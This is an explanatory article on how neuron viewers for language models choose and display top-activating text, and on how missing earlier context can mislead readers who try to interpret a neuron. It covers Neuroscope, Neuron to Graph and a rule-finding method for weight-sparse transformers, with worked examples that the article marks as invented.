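# How neuron viewers for language models show text, and what their readers conclude

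## How a neuron viewer turns activations into a page

A neuron viewer is a web page that shows what kind of text one small internal part of a language model responds to. The page prints the dozen or so passages from a large collection of real writing that drew the highest outputs from that part, and shades the places where the part responded. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, read these pages to guess what the part detects. If every passage contains a date and the shading always falls on the year, the part probably has something to do with years.

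The idea of studying part of a network through the input that activates it most is older than language models. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace it to Dumitru Erhan, who proposed in 2009 to compute the picture that maximizes the output of part of an image network. A program can do this by starting from a random picture and improving it in small steps. Text can't be changed in small steps, so people who work on language models mostly search existing text for the passages that activate a neuron most. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope did this for a range of models in 2022. Neuronpedia, a public platform, had pages for more than 64 million internal parts of Google's Gemma 3 models by early 2026. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, built a viewer for a type of neuron common in newer models, but put only a few selected neurons on their site because no human could look at all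 of them.

A neuron viewer page shows a few lines of each passage, but the model may have processed a thousand words before them. If the text that activated the neuron is outside those lines, the reader is guessing what the neuron responds to from the wrong evidence, and usually can't tell.

### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using whole words. Some writing systems, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words, and every language keeps gaining words, so no fixed list could include them all. A model can build an unfamiliar word from familiar pieces.

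The number of tokens per word depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) measured about 1.3 tokens per word for English and 1.5 for French with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Viewers' limits are in tokens, so this ratio is useful for converting them to words. For example, 128 tokens of French is about 85 words, a shortish paragraph.

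Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Gerstner and Schütze define a neuron as one element of the hidden layer inside the MLP block. Its output at a given token is a single number, called its activation.

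Feucht and Bau work through a toy example. Inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 reach a neuron whose weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A final step, ReLU, turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets −3.018 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

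Reading neurons one at a time runs into trouble, because many of them respond to things that have nothing to do with each other. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their hypothesis is that the model has more things to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each thing over several neurons. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the list of neuron activations *x* as a sum:

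*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and each *f* is a non-negative number that measures how much of that direction is present. Training penalises large totals of *f*, so nearly every *f* is zero on any one token. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its *f* is the feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues' model had 512 neurons, and the autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features.

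SAE features have not replaced neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Viewers exist for both neurons and features, and can treat either as a unit because each gives one number per token.

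### Why text after the peak cannot be the cause

The token with the highest activation in a passage is the peak token. A page often prints it in the middle of an excerpt, so the reader reads the text on both sides, but only the peak token and the text to its left can affect its activation.

Text after token *t* can't change the activation at *t*, written *a*ₜ, because the model uses causal attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule that token *t* can use only tokens 1 to *t*. The attention block enforces it by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which gives that position a weight of zero. The restriction also holds across layers. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains that position *k* in one layer uses only positions 1 to *k* of the layer before, and so on down to the raw tokens. The MLP block adds nothing from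 other positions, and the autoencoder computes its features from the numbers at a single position. Text generation relies on this restriction, since the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, which would go wrong if later tokens could change them.

Text to the right of the peak can still be informative, though not about what caused the activation. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that, in one of its modes, often fires on "once" in "once again". Its output pushes the model towards "again" as the next token. A reader who sees the phrase may well conclude that the neuron detects "again", even though that word had not yet appeared when the neuron fired.

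### The steps from corpus to page

Every viewer can show only texts from the corpus it starts with. Gerstner and Schütze used a random sample of 45,734 texts, a little over 20 million tokens, from Dolma, an open collection of training text. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used 10 billion tokens of web text plus a large set of chatbot conversations.

The designer then cuts the corpus into run windows, the stretches of text that the model reads when the activations are recorded. Practice varies widely. Gerstner and Schütze keep at most 1,024 tokens of each document. Choi and colleagues take 65 consecutive tokens from a random place in a web document and put a standard 30-token chat header in front of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) feeds the same autoencoder separate pieces of 128 or 512 tokens, and also contexts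 of 2,049 tokens made by joining texts end to end, so the length is a choice and not a property of the unit.

Where a tool cuts a long document also matters. Dropping the end loses any peaks in that part, but every remaining token keeps all the text before it. If the tool instead splits the document into pieces or samples from the middle, most tokens lose some of their preceding text, and the model computes their activations as if the document began where the excerpt does.

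Next the tool runs the model on the corpus and records the activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Choi and colleagues studied, has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a complete record would hold that many numbers for every token. In practice a tool keeps the highest values and perhaps a few averages. The designer also has to decide what counts as high, because in many newer models a neuron's output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues keep separate lists for positive and negative values.

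To rank passages, the tool needs one score per passage, and the usual choice is max-pooling, which scores a whole passage by its single highest activation:

*M*(*d*) = max over *t* of *a*ₜ(*d*)

Here *d* is a passage, the contents of one run window, and *t* runs over its tokens. A single token with an extreme activation is enough to rank a passage first, even if the unit barely activates on the rest of it.

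The tool keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, which form the top list. Gerstner and Schütze keep 16 and let each text appear only once per list, even if it has several high peaks. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing SAE features, ranks examples from Neuronpedia by maximum activation, removes repeated snippets and keeps up to 12.

The corpus and the ranking can together leave out much of what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) examines a feature whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly show it firing on the English word "the". When a program tried the model's vocabulary one token at a time in short templates, 22 tokens activated the feature, and none of them occurred in the 45 examples. The strongest was "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP. The paper notes that "endforeach" may well occur in the underlying corpus, even though it is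 missing from the examples.

The page then prints part of the run window, called the shown window. *SAEVerbalizer* uses up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak, at most 37 in all, or fewer than 30 English words. GLUScope's pages stop two tokens after the peak, and the later text they omit could not have caused it. Finally, a colour scale turns each activation into a shade behind its token. The shade marks where the unit responded, so the earlier text that caused the response may have no colour.

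### A French document with its cue at token 12

An invented case shows how these decisions interact. Take a French document of 1,024 tokens, roughly 680 words. Its heading contains the word *entretien*, "interview", at token 12. The unit responds to *mais*, "but", and responds strongly only when *entretien* has come earlier in the text. At token 700 there is a *mais* on which the activation reaches 9, the highest value in the document. Without the heading, the same *mais* would give 1. The heading is then the driving context, the earlier text without which the activation at the peak would be much lower. (Units that depend on distant or diffuse context are not a fantasy: Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found one in the small model GPT-2 that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.)

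Suppose a viewer runs the model on the whole document but prints only the peak token and the 32 tokens on either side. With the heading in context, the activation is 9, which puts the document in the top list. The page shows tokens 668 to 732, about 43 words of ordinary French with *mais* in the middle. It leaves out the heading, which is the cue and comes 656 tokens before the first word shown.

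A different tool cuts the document into eight pieces of 128 tokens, so the peak falls in the sixth piece, tokens 641 to 768. The model reads 59 tokens of that piece before it reaches *mais*, where the activation is 1. The tool never records the 9. The piece scores too low for the top list, and another piece takes its place. That might even be the first piece of the same interview, if another *mais* occurs in tokens 13 to 128, because the cue and the word would then share a run window.

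### Four situations behind similar excerpts

Four situations can produce a page with a shaded word and a little text around it, which differ in whether context drives the neuron's activation and, if so, where that context is.

For many units, earlier text doesn't matter. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that many per-token features are low-level, and that some just detect a single token. A unit that fires on every *mais* would be one of these. A reader is likely to read too much into the top passages for such a unit. If those passages happen to come from interviews, because the corpus contains so many, "contrast in interviews" looks like a good description, even though the unit fires on *mais* everywhere else too. A short excerpt does no harm here, and a longer one would add more coincidences that could mislead the reader.

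Sometimes the excerpt shows the context that drives the unit. For example, a unit might fire on *mais* only after *non seulement*, "not only", a few words before. The page then shows everything the reader needs, but the reader may pick out the wrong part. French writers often continue such a sentence with *mais aussi*, "but also", so *aussi* will appear in many excerpts and look just as relevant as *non seulement*. The reader can rule out *aussi* without any experiment, though, because it comes after the peak.

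In the interview example, where the model ran on the full document, its input included the context that drove the activation, but the page hid that context. The reader will probably take the visible word for the whole trigger, write "the French word *mais*", and expect the unit to fire strongly in novels and tax forms, where it won't. If a unit's peak tokens had less in common, the same reader might give up and call it uninterpretable. The recorded 9 is correct, because the model's input included the heading, and only the display is too short. The page can fix this by letting the reader unfold the rest of the run window, which shows *entretien* at token 12. The word would be hard to spot among 699 earlier tokens, but finding it near the top of a dozen unfolded documents would be a strong hint, and deleting it and running the model again would test the hunch.

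With 128-token pieces, the model never processes the context that drives the activation, and readers may wrongly conclude that the dependence doesn't exist or works only over short distances. The top list will favour passages where *entretien* happens to be close to *mais*, so the unit will seem to respond to that combination. A unit that needs several hundred tokens of earlier text to respond at all will look weak or random. Unfolding the text doesn't help, because the interview passage is probably not on the page, and even if the tool printed the whole original document, the activation shown would still be the one computed without the heading. Correcting this requires rerunning the model on longer windows across the whole corpus, because the ranking was also built from the wrong activations. A fully unfolded page doesn't reveal the problem, since it may show all 128 tokens the model processed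 and look complete even though the document had another 640 tokens before them.

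## Neuroscope: long passages behind short excerpts

Neel Nanda's Neuroscope runs its models on passages much longer than 128 tokens, so the input usually includes whatever earlier text affects how the model processes a word. Readers may still miss that text, because one passage is close to 800 words long and each neuron has twenty passages.

Neuroscope, built by the interpretability researcher Nanda, has a page for every MLP neuron in the models it covers. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), who reused the site's data in *DeepDecipher*, give the fullest account of it, counting 25 models and 20 passages per neuron. Eighteen are small models that Nanda trained for research, four are versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, and three belong to Pythia, a family of open models. The smallest have a single layer of 2,048 neurons, while GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers. The neuron counts in the project's code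 repository, also called DeepDecipher, add up to about 1.1 million, so probably no one has read most of these pages.

### How long the passages are

Garde and colleagues give the length of a passage as 1,024 tokens, but Gerstner and Schütze give 2,048. The shorter figure is almost certainly right for most of the site. The four GPT-2 models can't take more than 1,024 tokens at once, which rules out 2,048 for them. Garde and colleagues also worked directly with the passages, which they copied from the site and serve token by token.

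Some indirect evidence suggests that the passages for Nanda's own models are also 1,024 tokens long. The pages for twelve of these models are based on 1.4 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and 0.3 billion tokens of Python code. Nanda's *c4-code-tokenized-2b* dataset fits this description and has between one and ten million rows. If each row is one passage, 1.7 billion tokens would make about 1.66 million rows of 1,024 tokens, but only 830,000 rows of 2,048, which is below that range. The Pythia models can read 2,048 tokens, so their passages might be that long.

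With 1,024-token passages, the twenty on a page are a tiny part of what the model read:

| Corpus | Models | Tokens | Passages | Part shown for each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 4 GPT-2 | 9 billion | 8.8 million | 1 in 440,000 |
| The Pile | 6 of Nanda's, 3 Pythia | 2 billion | 1.95 million | 1 in 98,000 |
| C4 and Python | 12 of Nanda's | 1.7 billion | 1.66 million | 1 in 83,000 |

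The token counts are from Garde and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated by division. Nanda's tokenized copy of OpenWebText, *openwebtext-tokenized-9b*, has the same 9 billion figure in its name. Neuroscope runs each model on text similar to its training data, which is sensible because a neuron that detects Python comments would look meaningless on a corpus without code.

### What a reader sees first

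The published accounts give less detail about the page itself. Garde and colleagues describe 1,024-token snippets with every token coloured by its activation, but this describes their own site, not Neuroscope. Gerstner and Schütze say only that Neuroscope visualizes each neuron's top activations. Neither account specifies whether a Neuroscope page opens on a short excerpt, where it would cut one, whether a click unfolds the rest, or whether the page prints the position of the peak token and the range of activations.

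They may matter less than they would on a site with shorter passages, though. Twenty passages of 1,024 tokens come to 20,480 tokens, or nearly 16,000 words of English, and hardly anyone will spend the hour or so it takes to read that much for one neuron. Even with the whole passage on screen, a reader will look for the strongest colour, read only the sentence around it and move on to the next passage.

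### Neuron 456, from five tokens to a whole passage

Nanda's own example shows how much the size of that excerpt can matter. Neuron 456 in the one-layer SoLU model activates on " the" after " love" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens) in what seem to be comments on cutesy arts-and-crafts blogs. The comment below is invented to fit that description.

The five tokens around the peak might read "I love the ribbon and", and other passages would contain "love the colours" or "love the little owl". A reader would conclude that the neuron detects the phrase "love the" and would expect it to fire just as strongly in a film review or a letter home.

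About thirty tokens might read: "This is so adorable, Karen! What a sweet card for a new baby. I love the ribbon and those tiny buttons. Thanks for sharing!" Now the neuron seems to be about gushing compliments, perhaps on things people have made. The ribbon, the buttons and the thanks suggest this reading, but they come after " the", so only earlier words such as "adorable" and "sweet card" could have contributed to the activation.

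The whole passage might begin with instructions for making the card and a list of stamps and inks, followed by a dozen comments with names and dates. "Comments on a craft blog" becomes the obvious description only when the reader sees the passage at this length. The reader also couldn't see the list of inks until then, and it might contribute to the neuron's activation.

A one-layer model could respond to such a setting, but only crudely. Its single attention block can bring information about earlier tokens to the position of " the", where the neuron acts on the combined result. The model has no earlier layer that could identify the page as a blog. If the setting affects the neuron, it probably does so through individual words, with "stamp", "adorable" and "card" each adding a little.

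The top list gives some support to the view that neuron 456 is a craft-blog neuron rather than a "love the" neuron. If the neuron responded equally to every "love the", its highest-scoring passages should come from all the kinds of writing where people use the phrase. Twenty passages from craft blogs would then be odd, unless craft blogs account for most uses of the phrase in the corpus.

Max-pooling weakens this argument, because a page of comments may contain "love the" ten times. If the activation varies a little between occurrences for reasons unrelated to crafts, that page has ten chances of an unusually high value, while a film review with one "love the" has only one. Comment pages would then fill much of the top list even if the neuron didn't respond to their subject. Longer excerpts can't settle whether it does, since they would show the same craft blogs either way.

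### Why a consistent pattern is not enough

Nanda warned readers that a consistent pattern in a neuron's top passages doesn't show that the neuron responds only to that pattern, though it is good evidence that the neuron responds strongly to it.

This is partly because the page shows only the twenty passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on craft comments and 6 on legal contracts. If the corpus has at least twenty passages of craft comments, no contract will appear on the page, even if the neuron fires on contracts a thousand times as often. Nanda suggested a similar explanation for a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that had misled researchers. Its top examples from trivia questions were about song lyrics. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events or began with dates, and those from books involved taking objects out of containers. Each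 list looked coherent by itself. Nanda thinks that taking the top passages from the model's own training data helps but doesn't remove the problem.

The same caution applies to evidence that some models have unusually readable neurons. Anthropic researchers introduced SoLU (softmax linear unit), the activation function in most of Nanda's models. They had people look at about twenty snippets per neuron, each a few paragraphs long. The readers, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, quickly found a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons in SoLU models and 35% in ordinary ones. Nanda thought this was much better evidence that the neurons react strongly to the hypothesized pattern than that they react only to it.

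Readers can also get the pattern slightly wrong. Nanda gives the examples of a "cutlery" neuron that detects only forks, and a "romance novel" neuron that detects fiction in general, in a corpus where most of the fiction is romance. The craft-blog description could be wrong in the second way. Perhaps neuron 456 activates on any friendly comment section, and C4 happens to include a lot of text by card makers.

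### Typing in your own text

Nanda suggests trying to prove the description wrong with an interactive version of Neuroscope. The user loads a model, picks a layer and a neuron, types some text and sees the neuron's activation on every token. For neuron 456, a reader could test "I love the" on its own, then in a film review and in a craft comment. If all three give similar activations, the blog setting was a coincidence of the corpus. If the activation is much higher in the craft comment, the setting matters, and the reader can replace "adorable" and "card" to find out which words raise it. The reader could also try "I like the" in the craft comment, in case "love" matters less than it seems.

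A quicker check, which Nanda recommends, is to feed in only the last *k* tokens up to the peak and find the smallest *k* at which the neuron still activates strongly. Readers can't get this number from the coloured page. In the French interview, where the heading is at token 12 and *mais* at token 700, the activation would stay at 9 down to *k* = 689, then fall to 1 at *k* = 688, which cuts off the heading.

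Such tests can also mislead. Small edits can change the tokens. "Love" at the start of a line, for example, is a different token from " love" in mid-sentence, and a neuron may treat them differently. Nanda suggests splitting the text into tokens first and editing the list. A researcher can also stop testing too early. "Eiffel Tower" splits into four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". A neuron that fires on " Tower" might need only "E" and "iff" before it, and accept any token in place of "el". Deleting "Eiffel" might silence this neuron, and deleting everything before "Eiffel" might change nothing, so a researcher who ran only those two tests could wrongly conclude that the neuron responds specifically to "Eiffel Tower". Few people will care about this difference, but the same oversight could hide a more important one.

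With most activation functions, a neuron's activation depends only on its own input. SoLU, which neuron 456 uses, multiplies that input by the neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer, so the activation also depends on the other neurons' inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with inputs 3 and 1. The first neuron's share is e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and its activation is 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. If a change in the earlier text raises the second input to 3, the first neuron's share drops to 0.5 and its activation to 1.5, although its own input is unchanged. Removing the craft-blog text could therefore lower the activation of neuron 456 by raising the inputs of other neurons. In that case the activation would depend on context, but "this neuron detects craft words" would be the wrong explanation.

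Users of the interactive tool must also have a neuron in mind. In *Interactive Layerscope*, chris-lons and victorlf4 report that they didn't know which neuron to look at, so they built a version that shows the activations of a whole layer at once. They tried it on the tool's default text, a list of powers of 10. This is a reasonable way to find candidate neurons in a small model. The top passages are still useful for finding text for a neuron one has already chosen.

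### Which mistakes the long passages prevent

Neuroscope is most useful in the cases that short run windows handle worst. Nanda mentions a special token that marks the join between two texts, which suggests that the passages come from documents joined end to end and cut at regular intervals. If so, some passages begin in the middle of a document, and a cut can still separate a cue from the word it affects. If the cue comes *d* tokens before the word and each passage is *L* tokens long, the chance that both fall in the same passage is (*L* − *d*)/*L*, or zero if *d* is at least *L*.

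A cue 100 tokens back falls in the same passage 90% of the time with 1,024-token passages and 22% of the time with 128-token ones. The French heading is 688 tokens before *mais*, so 1,024-token passages keep the two together only about a third of the time. That is enough for a top list, because in a corpus with hundreds of such interviews, the passages that kept their headings would score 9 and the others 1, and the page would show the ones that scored 9. A 128-token passage can never contain both the heading and *mais*. Neuroscope has the same limitation for cues more than 1,023 tokens back, which could include the title of a long article or a definition in an early chapter.

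Even when the cue was in the model's input, the reader still has to find it by comparing the twenty passages. Joined documents make this harder, because the text above a peak may come from an unrelated document that was also in the input. A reader who scrolls up past the join may, for example, mistake a recipe for part of an interview.

If a neuron's activation doesn't depend on earlier text, the long passages only get in the reader's way. The *k*-token check is the best way to identify such a neuron, because its activation stays the same when only the peak token is left. Neurons that depend on just a few words before the peak are easy to interpret on almost any viewer, including Neuroscope.

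### The data's second life

Neuroscope's data are now more useful than the site itself. Gerstner and Schütze wrote in February 2026 that the site offers little beyond the top activations and doesn't keep up with newer models. All 25 of its models use either SoLU or GELU, an older standard activation function, so none has the gated neurons they built GLUScope for.

DeepDecipher republished the passages in 2023. Its code scrapes Neuroscope's pages into a database, and a server returns any neuron's record in a form that other programs can read, with each passage already split into tokens. This helps with the *k*-token check, because a researcher can cut the token list directly without the risk that copying the text will change the tokens. But DeepDecipher didn't run the models again for these records, so any cue that Neuroscope's passage boundaries cut off is also missing from the copy.

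Garde and colleagues show two other kinds of evidence beside the passages. For GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, they include descriptions written by GPT-4. For one six-layer SoLU model, they include graphs of the tokens that affect each neuron, made by a program that replaces tokens and measures how the activation changes. Unlike coloured text, a graph can show that an earlier word matters even though the neuron doesn't fire on it. A search of these graphs for "apple" found eight neurons. Judging by the other tokens in the graphs, Garde and colleagues assigned five to the company and two to the fruit, and could not decide about the last. They acknowledge that all three kinds of evidence start from the top passages, where a neuron's behaviour may not be typical.

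Neuroscope's data also went into Neuronpedia, a much larger viewer. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the platform started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and combined data from OpenAI and Neuroscope.

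## Measuring how much earlier text a unit needs

Nanda's advice to feed a neuron only the last few tokens works for one neuron at a time. A 2023 program automates this for every neuron in a small model by shortening the model's input and measuring how the activation changes. In a July 2026 study, the model still processes the full text, but a rule that describes when part of the model matters can use only a few tokens of it. That restriction is closer to the position of someone reading a viewer page.

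### Cutting a passage back to its last few tokens

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier program, which produced the graphs on DeepDecipher. The program starts from Neuroscope's top passages for a neuron.

For each passage, the program finds the peak token and deletes everything after it. It then deletes everything before the peak as well, runs the model on the peak token alone and records the activation. If this is less than half the activation in the full passage, the program puts back the token just before the peak and runs the model again. It keeps adding tokens to the left, one at a time, until it finds the smallest *k* for which

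*a*(last *k* tokens, ending at the peak) ≥ 0.5 × *a*(full passage)

Two invented units illustrate this measurement. One fires on "stop" at the end of "don't stop", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into " don", "'t" and " stop". The other is the French unit that fires strongly on *mais* only when the heading contains *entretien*.

| Tokens kept | Activation on "stop" | Activation on *mais* |
|---|---|---|
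| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 688 | 8 | 1 |
| 689 | 8 | 9 |

The full passages give activations of 8 for "stop" and 9 for *mais*, so the program must reach at least 4 and 4.5, respectively. It stops after 3 tokens in the English passage and 689 in the French one.

Most of the 689 French tokens still don't matter, so the program next replaces each token in turn with a padding token, a meaningless filler, and measures the effect:

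importance = 1 − (activation with the token replaced) / (activation with the token in place)

Replacing *entretien* lowers the activation from 9 to 1, so its importance is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Replacing an ordinary word in between changes nothing, so its importance is 0. (*Neuron to Graph* prints this fraction upside down. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, a shorter workshop version, print it correctly.)

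The program then uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, to generate replacements for each important token. It keeps the replacements that leave the activation on the peak token at no less than half its original value. This might show that "can't stop" also activates the English unit, even if all the top passages contained "don't stop".

Finally, the program combines the important tokens from all the passages into a graph whose paths end at the tokens on which the neuron fires. In the workshop version, a token needs an importance of 0.75 to appear in the graph, and less important tokens become wildcards that match any token.

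In one neuron's graph, "out" must come before the tokens on which the neuron fires, although the neuron never fires on "out" itself.

### Why later layers are harder

Foote and colleagues tested the program on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer, or 18,432 in total. For each neuron, the program built a graph from ten of the top twenty passages. They then used the graph to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten, counting any activation above half the neuron's maximum as firing. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on a single graphics card.

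Precision is the share of predicted firings that happened, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two. For comparison, a lookup table predicted firing on every token that had made the neuron fire in the first ten passages, whatever the text around it.

| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Lookup precision | Lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
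| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The lookup table's precision is the most useful column for readers of neuron pages, because the table uses only the information a reader gets from the coloured tokens. In the last layer, about four in five of its predictions are wrong. In these cases, the same word made the neuron fire in one place but not in another, so the earlier text must have made the difference. These results come from the neurons' top passages, where the right context is unusually common, so the lookup table would probably do even worse on ordinary text.

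The graphs beat the lookup table in every layer, but they also get worse in later layers. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons responding to more abstract things, which ten passages can't cover. The format of the graphs probably contributes too. A wildcard stands for exactly one token, so a path with a cue 30 tokens back won't match a text in which the same cue is 31 tokens back.

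Foote and colleagues also tried a stricter lookup table, which predicted firing only if the five preceding tokens matched those before a recorded firing. Its predictions of firing were usually right, but it missed between 74% and 87% of firings. It did best in the last layer, which they take as a sign that later neurons need longer and more specific context. Another possibility is that the top passages for these neurons contain more boilerplate, which repeats word for word.

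*Neuron to Graph* plots activation against the number of tokens kept, averaged over 100 neurons in each layer. The curves rise more slowly in later layers, so those neurons need more earlier text on average. The paper has no table of how long the shortened passages were, so this plot is the closest substitute.

The average curves are smooth, but a typical neuron's activation jumps when a particular token is added back to the text, as in both invented examples. One neuron in layer 4 depends on "category: reptiles" close to the peak. Its activation also jumps at each "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae. These endings appear at varying distances from the peak and can be much further back than the category line. A short excerpt would include the category line but omit the family name.

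Another neuron fires on many different words, provided they belong to a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a page cut off the first occurrence, this neuron would probably seem to fire at random.

### Where the cutting rule goes wrong

Foote and colleagues say only that they chose the 50% threshold by "empirical guidance", and the choice affects the result. At 30%, the program would stop at "'t stop" in the English example, because 3.1 is more than 30% of 8, and would not measure the effect of "don".

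A threshold can also hide the effect of context. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 6 on every *mais* and 10 on *mais* in an interview. The peak token alone passes the 50% test, so the program reports that the unit needs no earlier text, although the interview raises the activation by two thirds. Reporting the lengths at both 50% and 90% would show this effect, and reporting the whole curve would be better still.

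Cutting also moves the peak token, so a *mais* from position 700 ends up at position 20 when only 20 tokens remain. This can matter because many models encode a token's position as well as its identity. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adapted the program to SAE features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they added a check that puts a padding token in front of the shortened text and tests whether the shift matters. This should catch features that depend on an exact position, but a shift of one place is too small to reveal a gradual effect.

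Many transformers develop extremely large internal values at the first position, which is where the program's first run puts the peak token. A unit that fires on every *mais* might therefore fail to fire when *mais* is the whole input. The program would then report that the unit needs an earlier word, when any filler would be enough. Putting a start marker in front of the text avoids most of this problem.

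*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has some evidence on how much short inputs matter. A language model wrote texts meant to activate particular features and marked the tokens where the features should fire. In around 30% of the texts, the first marked token had at most five tokens before it. These texts failed more often than the others, but most still activated the feature. The effect looks modest, and some of the failures may have come from missing context rather than the token's early position.

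A feature can stay at zero because context is missing. *From Input to Output* describes one that stayed at zero for every word in a vocabulary scan with short templates, but fired on some of the same words when the program added a context with "Despite". Anyone who relied on the short templates would have thought the feature was dead.

A different problem arises when several cues would each be enough. Suppose the French interview also contains *journaliste* 80 tokens before *mais*, and either that word or *entretien* brings the activation to 9. The program stops at *journaliste*, with 81 tokens, and never reaches the heading. That text is sufficient, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the heading has no influence. Replacing single words in the full passage would be even more misleading, because with either word gone, the other would keep the activation at 9, and both would get an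 importance of zero. Comparing several passages can help, because some may contain only one of the two cues. If a unit responds to many words that each add a little, as some neurons in the next section do, none of them may reach 0.75 and the graph may show no context.

Cutting earlier text can even raise the activation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a model that tracks how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 100 tokens would give an average of 0.02. If the nearer bracket is the tenth token from the end, keeping only the last ten tokens gives 1/10 = 0.1, five times as much. The program would stop there and report that one bracket is enough, even though the signal is supposed to measure how many there are. On very long lists, the average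 gets so diluted that the model itself treats a nested list as a flat one.

The program therefore returns the length of the shortest recent text that was enough in one passage, which may be less than all the text that mattered. This length also can't exceed the run window. Gao and colleagues' 2024 version ran on inputs of 64 tokens, so it could not have found the French heading. They acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. But their version improves on the original by using a random sample of a feature's activations instead of only the highest, so it also covers ordinary cases.

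### A rule with eight tokens of look-back

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of units. A weight is a fixed number that multiplies values inside the model, but it affects the model's predictions much more on some tokens than on others. On Neuronpedia, Marin-Llobet described the goal as writing a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a given weight matters.

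The main model was a small one trained on Python code, from Gao and colleagues' 2025 work. Its training forces about 99% of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The hope is that each remaining weight does something simple enough to describe.

The procedure sets one weight to zero, runs the model on a large amount of code and compares its predictions with the original ones at every token. It collects the tokens with the largest changes until they account for 90% of the total change. It then gives a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, each of these tokens with eight tokens on either side. The language model writes 100 candidate rules per weight, each a short Python function that returns true or false for any token in a text, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring one.

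The score compares four values of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *L*₀ is the loss of the original model, and *L*₋ is the loss without the weight. *L*ₜ is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule is true, and *L*ₓ is the loss when it is active only where the rule is false.

recovery = 1 − (*L*ₜ − *L*₀) / (*L*₋ − *L*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*L*ₓ − *L*₀) / (*L*₋ − *L*₀)

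score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. With the weight active only where the rule is true, the loss is 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. With the weight active only where the rule is false, the loss is 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, a rule that was always true would pass with a perfect score. A rule that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

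One of the weights belongs to a circuit, a small group of connected parts, that helps the model end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while the text is still inside a string. The best rule Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens. Earlier tokens help because a quotation mark can look the same whether it opens or closes a string.

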